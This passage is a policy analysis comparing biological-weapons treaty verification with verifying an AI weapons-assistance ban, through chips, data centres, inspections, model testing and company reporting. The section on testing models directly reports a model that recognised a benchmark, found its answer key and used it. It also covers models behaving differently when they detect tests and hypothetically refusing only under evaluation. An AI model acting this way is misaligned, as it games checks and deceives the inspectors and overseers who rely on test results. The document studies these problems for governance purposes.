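| How easy it is to hide or copy | One room may be enough, and microbes multiply | Training is hard to hide, but the finished file is easy to copy | Easy to hide and to copy exactly |
| Who holds the secrets | Governments (biodefence) and companies (strains and methods) | Mainly companies | Often nobody, because the files are public |

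### Where the two are alike

A ban on AI weapons assistance would depend on purpose, as Article I does. Biological inspectors had a partial way around the difficulty of verifying purpose. Rosenberg explained in 2001 that they could judge whether a laboratory's capabilities made sense for its stated purpose without learning exactly what it was doing. Inspectors in Iraq became good at spotting mismatches between the two.

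The method would not work well on a general language model. Its developer wants it to answer questions about almost everything, so it is not suspicious if the model can answer more microbiology questions than its customers need. Specialised design tools would be easier to judge. An inspector could reasonably ask why a company had used data on viruses that infect people to train a program for designing industrial enzymes.

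Safety testing can also look like a violation. To find out whether its model would help someone make a weapon, a company has to ask it to. Testers write dangerous questions, experts grade the answers, and the company may retrain a copy of the model to bring out everything it knows. The company is left with a file of the most useful answers and perhaps a copy of the model that refuses nothing, and a weapons maker would want both. An international agreement might even require such work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test how far new models increase access to weapons of mass destruction. An inspector who found the results would face the same difficulty as one who had found the CIA's model germ bomb, especially if a government had done the testing in secret.

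Companies in both fields also have secrets that are easy to steal, such as a drug company's strain of microbe or an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. The methods used to build it can be stolen too. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that these methods are often small pieces of knowledge, and doubts that AI companies could keep out a determined and well-funded government. Developers would therefore have as much reason to worry that an inspector would copy the weights onto a memory stick as drug companies had to worry that one would pick up a microbe on a swab.

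Someone can copy a pathogen culture or a model file without anything going missing. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed all its biological weapons, and a company told to delete a dangerous model could not prove that no copy remained.

### Chips and data centres

The best argument that AI is different is that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five leading American developers were using in December 2025, measured against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be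 anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Even so, operations of this size could not pass for a small laboratory. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were then operating worldwide, so the five developers' share was about 38%. If companies took longer than assumed to install new chips, the world total was nearer 12 million and the share about half. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generators and scientific models, among other uses. Inspectors who watched only the five would therefore miss much of the hardware.

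Ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated than its use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This would help inspectors, because a developer that understated its activity would also need its cloud provider's records to match. UNSCOM made progress in Iraq by comparing what the government told it with what foreign suppliers had sold.

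Chip production is even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Biology has no comparable bottleneck, as the Pentagon showed with its Nevada germ factory.

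Large data centres are also visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually sheds the heat through rows of cooling towers or large chillers. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a trial in which software searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Mahley had argued that chemical weapons plants were easier to police because an undeclared one would be suspicious in itself. A very large undeclared data centre would be suspicious too, although inspectors would still need to rule out other heavy users of electricity, such as cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 of these, some of them very large.

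A satellite photograph does not show what the chips are doing, and it may not be possible to account for all of them. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but together they would provide more computing power than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a government could hide a large cluster on the seabed. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out.

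### How many sites inspectors could reach

The formula used earlier for the 2001 protocol gives the chance that a random visit reaches an illicit site in a given year as V/R, the number of visits divided by the number of relevant sites. The table applies this formula to AI and assumes 90 visits a year, the most random visits the composite text allowed. The developer count is the six leading Chinese AI firms in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* plus the five American ones.

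| Where inspectors might go | Number | Chance of a visit each year | Chance of at least one visit in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | 11 | Certain, with about eight visits each | Certain |
| Data centres above 10 megawatts | 335–1,325 | 7–27% | 50–96% |
| Declared biological sites under the composite text | 2,500 (assumed) | 3.6% | 31% |
| Data centres above 0.1 megawatts | 10,000–30,000 | 0.3–0.9% | 3–9% |

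The data centre figures are 2023 estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten take from earlier research. They cover all data centres, not only those for AI, and probably omit some large sites that existed at the time. Companies have built many more data centres since, so the true chances for large data centres are likely lower than the table suggests.

The first row is still very different from anything in biology. Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that regular visits to every declared biological site would require a larger inspectorate than any government was willing to consider. A fairly small team could visit every leading AI developer several times a year. The team would not need to choose sites at random, and a government could not avoid a visit by using a developer that was not on the list, as it could have done in biology by using an undeclared laboratory.

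Frequent visits would also help make up for the low chance that any one visit exposes a violation. If that chance were one in five, as in the earlier biological example, eight visits would expose the violation 83% of the time. This figure is optimistic because it assumes the visits are independent, and a trick that fooled the first team would probably fool the next.

Covering the large data centres would be harder, but it has precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. The number of data centres above 10 megawatts is of a similar order. States also declared 97 chemical weapons factories for inspection and destruction.

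In the last row, with 10,000 sites or more, inspectors would have less than a 1% chance of reaching any given site in a year, about the same as for the biological sites in the earlier example.

### Smaller, copied and modified models

A weapons-assistance ban would probably have to cover even smaller sites than those in the last row, because it concerns the help a model gives as well as how a company trains it. Answering questions takes far fewer chips than training. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container, with air conditioning like an ordinary building's. The cluster uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. If inspectors had to search a million buildings, 90 visits a year would give them a one-in-11,000 chance of reaching the right one in a given year.

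Even some of the research behind frontier models can be done in a small room. Scher cites a study which found that around half of the technical advances used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because ideas that work on a small scale may fail on a large one.

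Many developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. Neither figure measures help with biological weapons, but if the ability to give such help spreads at a similar pace, inspectors who had secured every closed model could find the same help available for download within a year.

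Open-weight developers need large data centres, so inspectors could visit them before a release. Inspections would achieve little afterwards, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and every copy adds another site to inspect. Anthrax can also be grown from a single sample, but that takes a microbiologist, who then has to store it, whereas a copy of the weights needs only a disk. Developers could avoid the problem by leaving dangerous material out of training or by not releasing the weights.

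The problem would get worse as methods improve, because developers can then reach a given ability with fewer chips. An agreement that monitored only large clusters would have to keep lowering its limit. Experts already disagree about where the limit should start. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, and the highest of those limits is a thousand times the lowest.

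### Testing a model directly

An inspector could ask an AI model for help with a weapon a thousand times, in different words and languages, and record how often it helps. This tests what the model does, so nobody has to establish what its developer intended. Biology has no close equivalent, because an inspector cannot test a government's intentions under controlled conditions.

Inspectors would first need to know that they were testing the right model, because a company could show them a well-behaved version and run another for selected customers. Baker and colleagues therefore treat testing a declared model and checking for undeclared ones as separate tasks. A good result is also weak evidence of what a model could do if someone tried harder to draw out its abilities. Scher notes that nobody can yet reliably determine the upper limit of what a model can do, and concludes that test scores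 can justify further investigation but cannot establish whether a state is complying.

The newest difficulty is that models often recognise tests. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had suspected it was being tested while taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model worked out which test it was, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues use the case in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) to argue that developers cannot assume a model will behave the same way in real use as in a test.

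Anthropic has also used a technique for reading models' internal activity, and found signs that a model recognised it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive code. In real conversations the figure was under 1%. Models seem to recognise tests more often than they say so, so inspectors could not rely on a model to disclose that it had noticed one.

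*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The team, which included staff from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.89, which means that, given one record of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time.

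This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to look for them, but not that they do so unprompted. The records of real use came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's customers type. But researchers using other methods have found similar signs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied represented tests and real use differently in their internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

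A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the best evidence that it can, which comes from experiments by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model helps with 30% of dangerous requests from real users, but detects 80% of tests and refuses whenever it does. Inspectors will see it help only 6% of the time, because it responds to only a fifth of their questions as it would to a real user's. If the agreement allowed a rate of up to 10%, the model would pass, although its real rate was three times the limit. Inspectors could correct the result if they knew how often the model detected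 tests, but that is the hardest number to obtain. Asking more questions of the same kind would only measure the misleading 6% more precisely.

A test can also overstate how badly a model behaves in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a test because it can tell that its actions have no real consequences.

A government that wanted to cheat could deliberately train a model to recognise inspectors' questions and refuse them, much as Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. Questions about making weapons would probably be easy to spot, since few ordinary users ask them. A pass would therefore be weaker evidence than a failure, because a model that refuses every time may be safe or may have recognised the inspectors' questions, while one that gives them a workable method has clearly failed.

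Testers have partial remedies. They can build tests from real conversations, although when Li and colleagues replaced the later messages with new ones, traces of the original model still affected the results. They can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test and suppress them, as several research teams have done. That requires access to the weights, which closed developers do not give outsiders. A treaty could grant inspectors this access, but it would expose the weights, the secret companies most want to protect.

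### Which treaties researchers choose as models

Researchers who look to past treaties for ways of verifying AI agreements mostly prefer the nuclear and chemical ones to the BWC. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early survey by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), is among Koopmanschap and Barten's eight proposals. According to their summary, it already covered inspectors in data centres, satellites, checks on chip factories and whistleblower protection. In a related set of case studies, *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil and colleagues compared the BWC with the IAEA, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the American-Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They concluded that inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical systems, and that the BWC suffered from having none.

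Their own examples support a weaker conclusion, that inspectors did well at counting what governments declared and at following up leads but were less good at finding what governments hid. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors confirmed it only afterwards. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in 2022. Scher adds that no state has ever used its right under the chemical treaty to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory.

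More recent work shows the same preference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical systems the strongest precedents for a binding agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest treaty to what it proposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a good parallel between controlling chips and controlling the ingredients of chemical weapons, but stresses that every such comparison has significant limits.

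These choices make sense because most of the proposals would restrict the training of more powerful models. Chips are then the equivalent of uranium or chemical ingredients, and inspectors can count them. A weapons-assistance ban would also have to cover existing models, including some that people can run without many chips, and the nuclear precedent is much less useful for that.

Even for large-scale training, much of the equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how developers use thousands of chips over several months. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think all six methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but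 expect that cheats could get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about the near term, because inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that no method can yet detect harmful outcomes from an AI system in advance with the kind of evidence arms inspectors have relied on, which is physical measurements that experts from either side could check against agreed standards. The objection is strong against testing a model's behaviour, where two teams might disagree about what a refusal proves, but weaker against counting chips or measuring electricity use.

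Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals pay more attention to monitoring known data centres than to finding hidden ones, although they expect the search for hidden ones to fail first as computing needs shrink. Scher also considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most effective at finding them. Defectors and intelligence also helped expose the Soviet biological programme. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers turn to norms, transparency and confidence-building measures where formal verification is not feasible. BWC members have relied on such measures since 1987.

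## Voluntary reporting on AI weapons risks so far

AI companies already publish reports on whether their models could help someone make a weapon. As with the BWC returns, many promised reports are missing and hardly anyone checks the rest. But the leading developers admit to more unwelcome findings than governments do in their returns, and legislators in Europe and several American states have started to make such reporting compulsory.

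| Scheme | Who takes part | Record | Who checks the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | 12 had published a safety framework by December 2025 | No official body |
| Hiroshima reports (2025) | Any organisation in an eligible country | 25 reports in the first round | Officials check only that they are complete |
| System cards | Developers, for each new model | 5 of 9 leading developers described biological and chemical tests (June 2026) | Outside testers, on some subjects |
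| White House accord (2026) | 6 companies | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 | Auditors that the companies hire |

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep risk below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

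Several companies published their frameworks that week. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

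Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) published their document, the same as the share of BWC members that filed returns in 2024. The companies' record is arguably worse, because each had volunteered and had only one document to publish. Missing BWC returns are usually explained by a lack of staff, but that explanation is less convincing for a company that can train a large AI model.

The frameworks that do exist are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every competitor's best practices would reach 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The study found the commitments too loosely worded for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had complied.

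Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, whereas a BWC member can ignore the annual forms but cannot change them without everyone else's consent. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. The Seoul promise, as Freshfields summarises it, made no exception for what rivals do, though a company can reasonably argue that stopping alone would hand its customers to a less careful rival. Readers can no longer learn from these frameworks what the companies would do in a crisis.

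### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023 the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima AI Process. It then asked the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, to find ways of monitoring who follows the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire on 7 February 2025. Its seven parts cover subjects such as risk assessment, security and incidents, but none is devoted to weapons, so the organisations that respond largely decide for themselves how much to say about them.

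The OECD published the first 19 reports that April, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The first round eventually produced 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Early participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also several Japanese telecoms companies and Fayston Preparatory School, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy group CAIDP. As with the BWC returns, the total counts a school's report the same as one from a company training frontier models.

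Of the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute tracks, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are Chinese, and the institute notes that they fall outside the G7.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a shorter version to attract small and medium-sized firms. More than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it, including Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (OECD 2026). The OECD asked for reports by 1 September for its next review, and has since begun publishing its analysis of them, starting with *Inside AI risk management*. The simpler form will probably raise the total, but, as with partial BWC returns, readers may learn little more about the few companies that matter most for weapons risk.

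The OECD's role is much like that of the BWC's Implementation Support Unit. Under the pilot rules in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD officials confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance" of the answers. The OECD may remove an organisation from its website for giving false information, but it would have to learn of the falsehood from someone else.

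The wording on deadlines has also softened, as it did for the BWC returns after 1986. The pilot rules required organisations to report at least every 12 months, whereas the launch announcement only "invited" them to update their reports annually. The OECD does better on openness, because it publishes every report in full, while most BWC returns remain restricted.

### What developers say about biology and chemistry

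The most specific information comes from system cards, the reports on abilities, tests and safeguards that developers publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute compared one leading model from each of nine companies, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer and model | What the company concluded about biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Hard to be confident whether it crosses the threshold for help with known weapons; below the threshold for new ones |
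| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | "High" capability, but below "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the company's threshold for serious help |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Test results, but no overall risk level |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | No details of any tests |

Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get dangerous help from its model. The experts found the model very good at pulling together published research, but weak at anything that needed a new approach and too confident that its suggestions would work. The company decided that the model still needed strong safeguards.

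OpenAI's tests included three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures. The company compared GPT-5.5 with 12 scientists who had doctorates, and a score of 36.4% was enough to beat 80% of them. GPT-5.5 did better than the human experts on some tests of knowledge. It scored below OpenAI's thresholds on tests of whether it could design biological materials or plan laboratory work by itself, the abilities the company considers most relevant to its "Critical" level.

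These reports are more revealing than a BWC return. Germany's return for 2011 gave the floor area of an army laboratory but not what its staff could do with a pathogen. Meta, by contrast, wrote that its model would be high-risk without safeguards. Companies can be this frank partly because building a model with extensive knowledge of biology breaks no rule, and they can present the danger and its solution together. An impressive result also advertises the product. If a future agreement treated the same result as evidence of a violation, companies would probably become less frank.

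The lack of details from four companies is a serious gap. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have released open-weight models, which they cannot recall. Their models may be no more dangerous than the others, but outsiders have to find that out for themselves.

Even the better reports lack the most direct evidence, which comes from uplift trials. In these trials, researchers give one group an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do at a task relevant to making a weapon. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run one on the model it examined. Anthropic had run trials on the previous version of Claude, and Panoplia Laboratories had tested whether several models, including an older Gemini, helped novices with practical laboratory work. New models come out faster than researchers can organise such trials, so developers rely on written tests, which reveal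 little about manual skill and which a model may recognise as tests.

### Who checks the reports

The institute found no company among the nine that had commissioned independent experts to check the accuracy of its dangerous-capability tests and the conclusions it drew from them.

Outside testing is more common than outside review. Testers put their own questions to the model, while a reviewer would examine the company's data and judge whether the results justify its conclusions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested GPT-5.5's biological abilities. Meta hired several organisations to help with its biological assessments, and Google used outside testers for chemical and biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.7's hacking skills and alignment, but not its biological abilities.

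Developers set most of the terms of outside testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it had given an outside tester lasted between two and three weeks, and that testers finished only after many of its own staff were already using the model. OpenAI and Google both have the final say on what their reports include about testers' findings. Both offer to pay testers, though they say payment does not depend on the results. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow professional rules and have a legal right to see the accounts.

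Governments can test more independently, but they often keep the results secret. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In September ARI (2026), an American group that lobbies on AI policy, joined other advocates in urging President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. There is good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon might help someone make one. But tests can't do much to reassure other governments that never see the results.

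That leaves outside scorers, who can judge only what companies disclose. For the Future of Life Institute's index, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On risk assessment alone, the top three companies each got a C+ and four got an F.

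The grades warrant some caution and are less useful than the record of which companies reported which tests. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute as well as for hiding something. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' statements and has to assume that official reports are true.

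### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese or European developer.

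The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

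The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies will hire auditors a month before they have to adopt the standards those auditors would presumably apply. None of the dated commitments mentions biological or chemical weapons or requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is fair because there is little agreement on what a competent audit of an AI model involves.

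None of the accord's deadlines has passed yet, so no company is late. The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments in one way, by requiring each company to bring in an outsider. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### Reporting that the law requires

Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties under the European Union's AI Act since August 2025. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed it by June 2026. xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused to sign, and the three Chinese companies had taken no public position. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

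Under the code, signatories must assess the risks of their most capable models, including help with chemical and biological weapons. They must use the best available tests and, in most cases, independent outside evaluators. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. The law counts expert-level help with making or releasing a biological or chemical weapon as a source of such risk. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if it finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act generally gives developers 72 hours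 to report a safety incident.

California's definition of a critical incident leaves out the case that matters most for a ban on AI weapons assistance. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the definition covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model. If a model gave someone a workable method for producing a toxin and the police arrested that person before anyone was hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report the help as a critical incident, although other governments would want to know about it.

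Outsiders can see only part of the compliance record. Under the European code, companies send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary. California's emergency services office receives the incident reports and is to publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. The public evidence so far consists mainly of documents such as safety frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated as the legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect.

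Companies also appear to have prepared unevenly. In February 2026 Anthropic published procedures for reporting incidents under the Californian and European rules. That spring, OpenAI told the institute it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. This may mean only that OpenAI had no policy beyond its legal duties, and it does not show that the company failed to report anything.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent checks. From January 2028, its law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must receive unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit will cover whether the developer has met its obligations under the law, including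 those in its own framework, so a vague framework will make the audit easier to pass.

### What changes when companies report instead of states

A government can demand documents from a company, fine it or stop a product. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. BWC members have no comparable powers over a member whose return looks false. Companies also hold most of the relevant facts, unlike the officials who compile BWC returns.

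Company reports reveal little about what governments do. A military might run a model without the usual safeguards or train its own, and neither would appear in a system card. Even a supplier may not know how a government uses its model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the company's system had been used in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children.

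California can require a report from a developer that does business there, but China cannot check whether the report is honest, and American officials have the same difficulty with Chinese companies. China already requires some safety assessments before a company offers an AI service to the public. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national standard in China that explicitly covered the risks of frontier models, though official guidance on AI safety mentions biological and chemical weapons.

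### Reports between governments

No government appears to report regularly to other governments on AI weapons risk. The BWC forms contain no questions about AI. The Hiroshima questionnaire comes closest, since governments asked for it and an intergovernmental body runs it, but the organisations that fill it in answer for themselves, not for their countries.

People have proposed something closer to the BWC system. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research centre at the University of California, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. In the proceedings, Sarah Shoker and others recommended six kinds: crisis hotlines, shared information about incidents, system cards and similar documents, labels showing where AI-made content came from, joint testing and exercises, and shared data sets and evaluations. Some were meant for companies and some for governments.

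Companies have adopted much of what the workshop proposed for them, though not entirely because of it, since some were already publishing system cards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later signed an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The agreement covers security flaws, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including through chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but did not say which members or what the information concerned. Governments and the public therefore have to rely on the forum's account.

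There is much less public evidence of action on the proposals that needed governments to deal with one another, such as crisis hotlines. American policy may be one obstacle. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation rejected "global governance" of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). An annual exchange of reports would be far milder than global governance, and the United States already takes part in one under the BWC.

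## Designing returns and follow-up checks for AI weapons assistance

BWC members can skip their returns without penalty, no official has to read the ones that arrive, and a government that notices a gap has no routine way of asking about it. Governments designing returns for AI could change each of these things. Most of the changes are easy to write down, but it is harder to know whether they would work. Past experience supports some of them, and nobody has tried others.

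| Weakness in the BWC | Possible rule for AI | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for failing to file | A late state loses its vote until it files | The composite text had a similar penalty, but it never took effect |
| Secret defensive work goes unreported | Measurable triggers that cover military models too | The American omissions revealed in 2001 |
| Nobody has to read the returns | A technical office reads each one and lists the gaps | The BWC shows the cost of having no reader; the benefit of having one is conjecture |
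| No routine questions | Fixed deadlines for questions and answers | Partly the disputes of 1997 and 2022 |
| A suspected state or its ally can block an inquiry | A visit goes ahead unless a large majority stops it | The chemical treaty has this rule, but no state has used it |
| Insiders who expose cheating have no protection | Legal protection and asylum | Strong support from the Soviet and Iraqi cases |
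| Consensus keeps the forms out of date | Technical changes take effect unless over a third of members object | The BWC shows the need; whether states would accept it is conjecture |

### What triggers a report

The duty to report a model should depend on something an outsider can measure, and it should apply to armies as well as companies. If it depended on the model's purpose, a government could easily avoid reporting any model by describing it as vaccine research.

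Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would require states to report any training run above 10²² operations before it began. The draft would ban runs above 10²⁴. It is meant to stop companies from building AI that could overpower humanity. An agreement on weapons assistance has a different aim, so it could adopt the reporting rule without the ban.

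The lower limit of 10²² operations would cover many small firms and university groups. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses. If developers get 40% of that in practice, 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, would reach the lower limit in about 18 days. The same cluster would need five years to reach the higher limit of 10²⁴, but 100 H100s in a shipping container could do it in under ten months. The higher limit would still cover models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The higher limit probably suits general models, and the lower one suits models trained on data about pathogens or toxins, since specialised tools can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

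Computing power should not be the only trigger for reporting, because retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals takes little of it. States should also report events such as a developer publishing a model's weights, a thief copying them, or a company switching off safeguards for a customer. A high score on a test of weapons knowledge should also trigger a report. Developers could avoid that trigger by not testing, so they should have to test any model above the computing limit.

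An annual return alone would be too slow for AI, because inspections achieve little once a model's weights are public. States could file a full return each year and add each new model at least 30 days before its release.

### What a return contains

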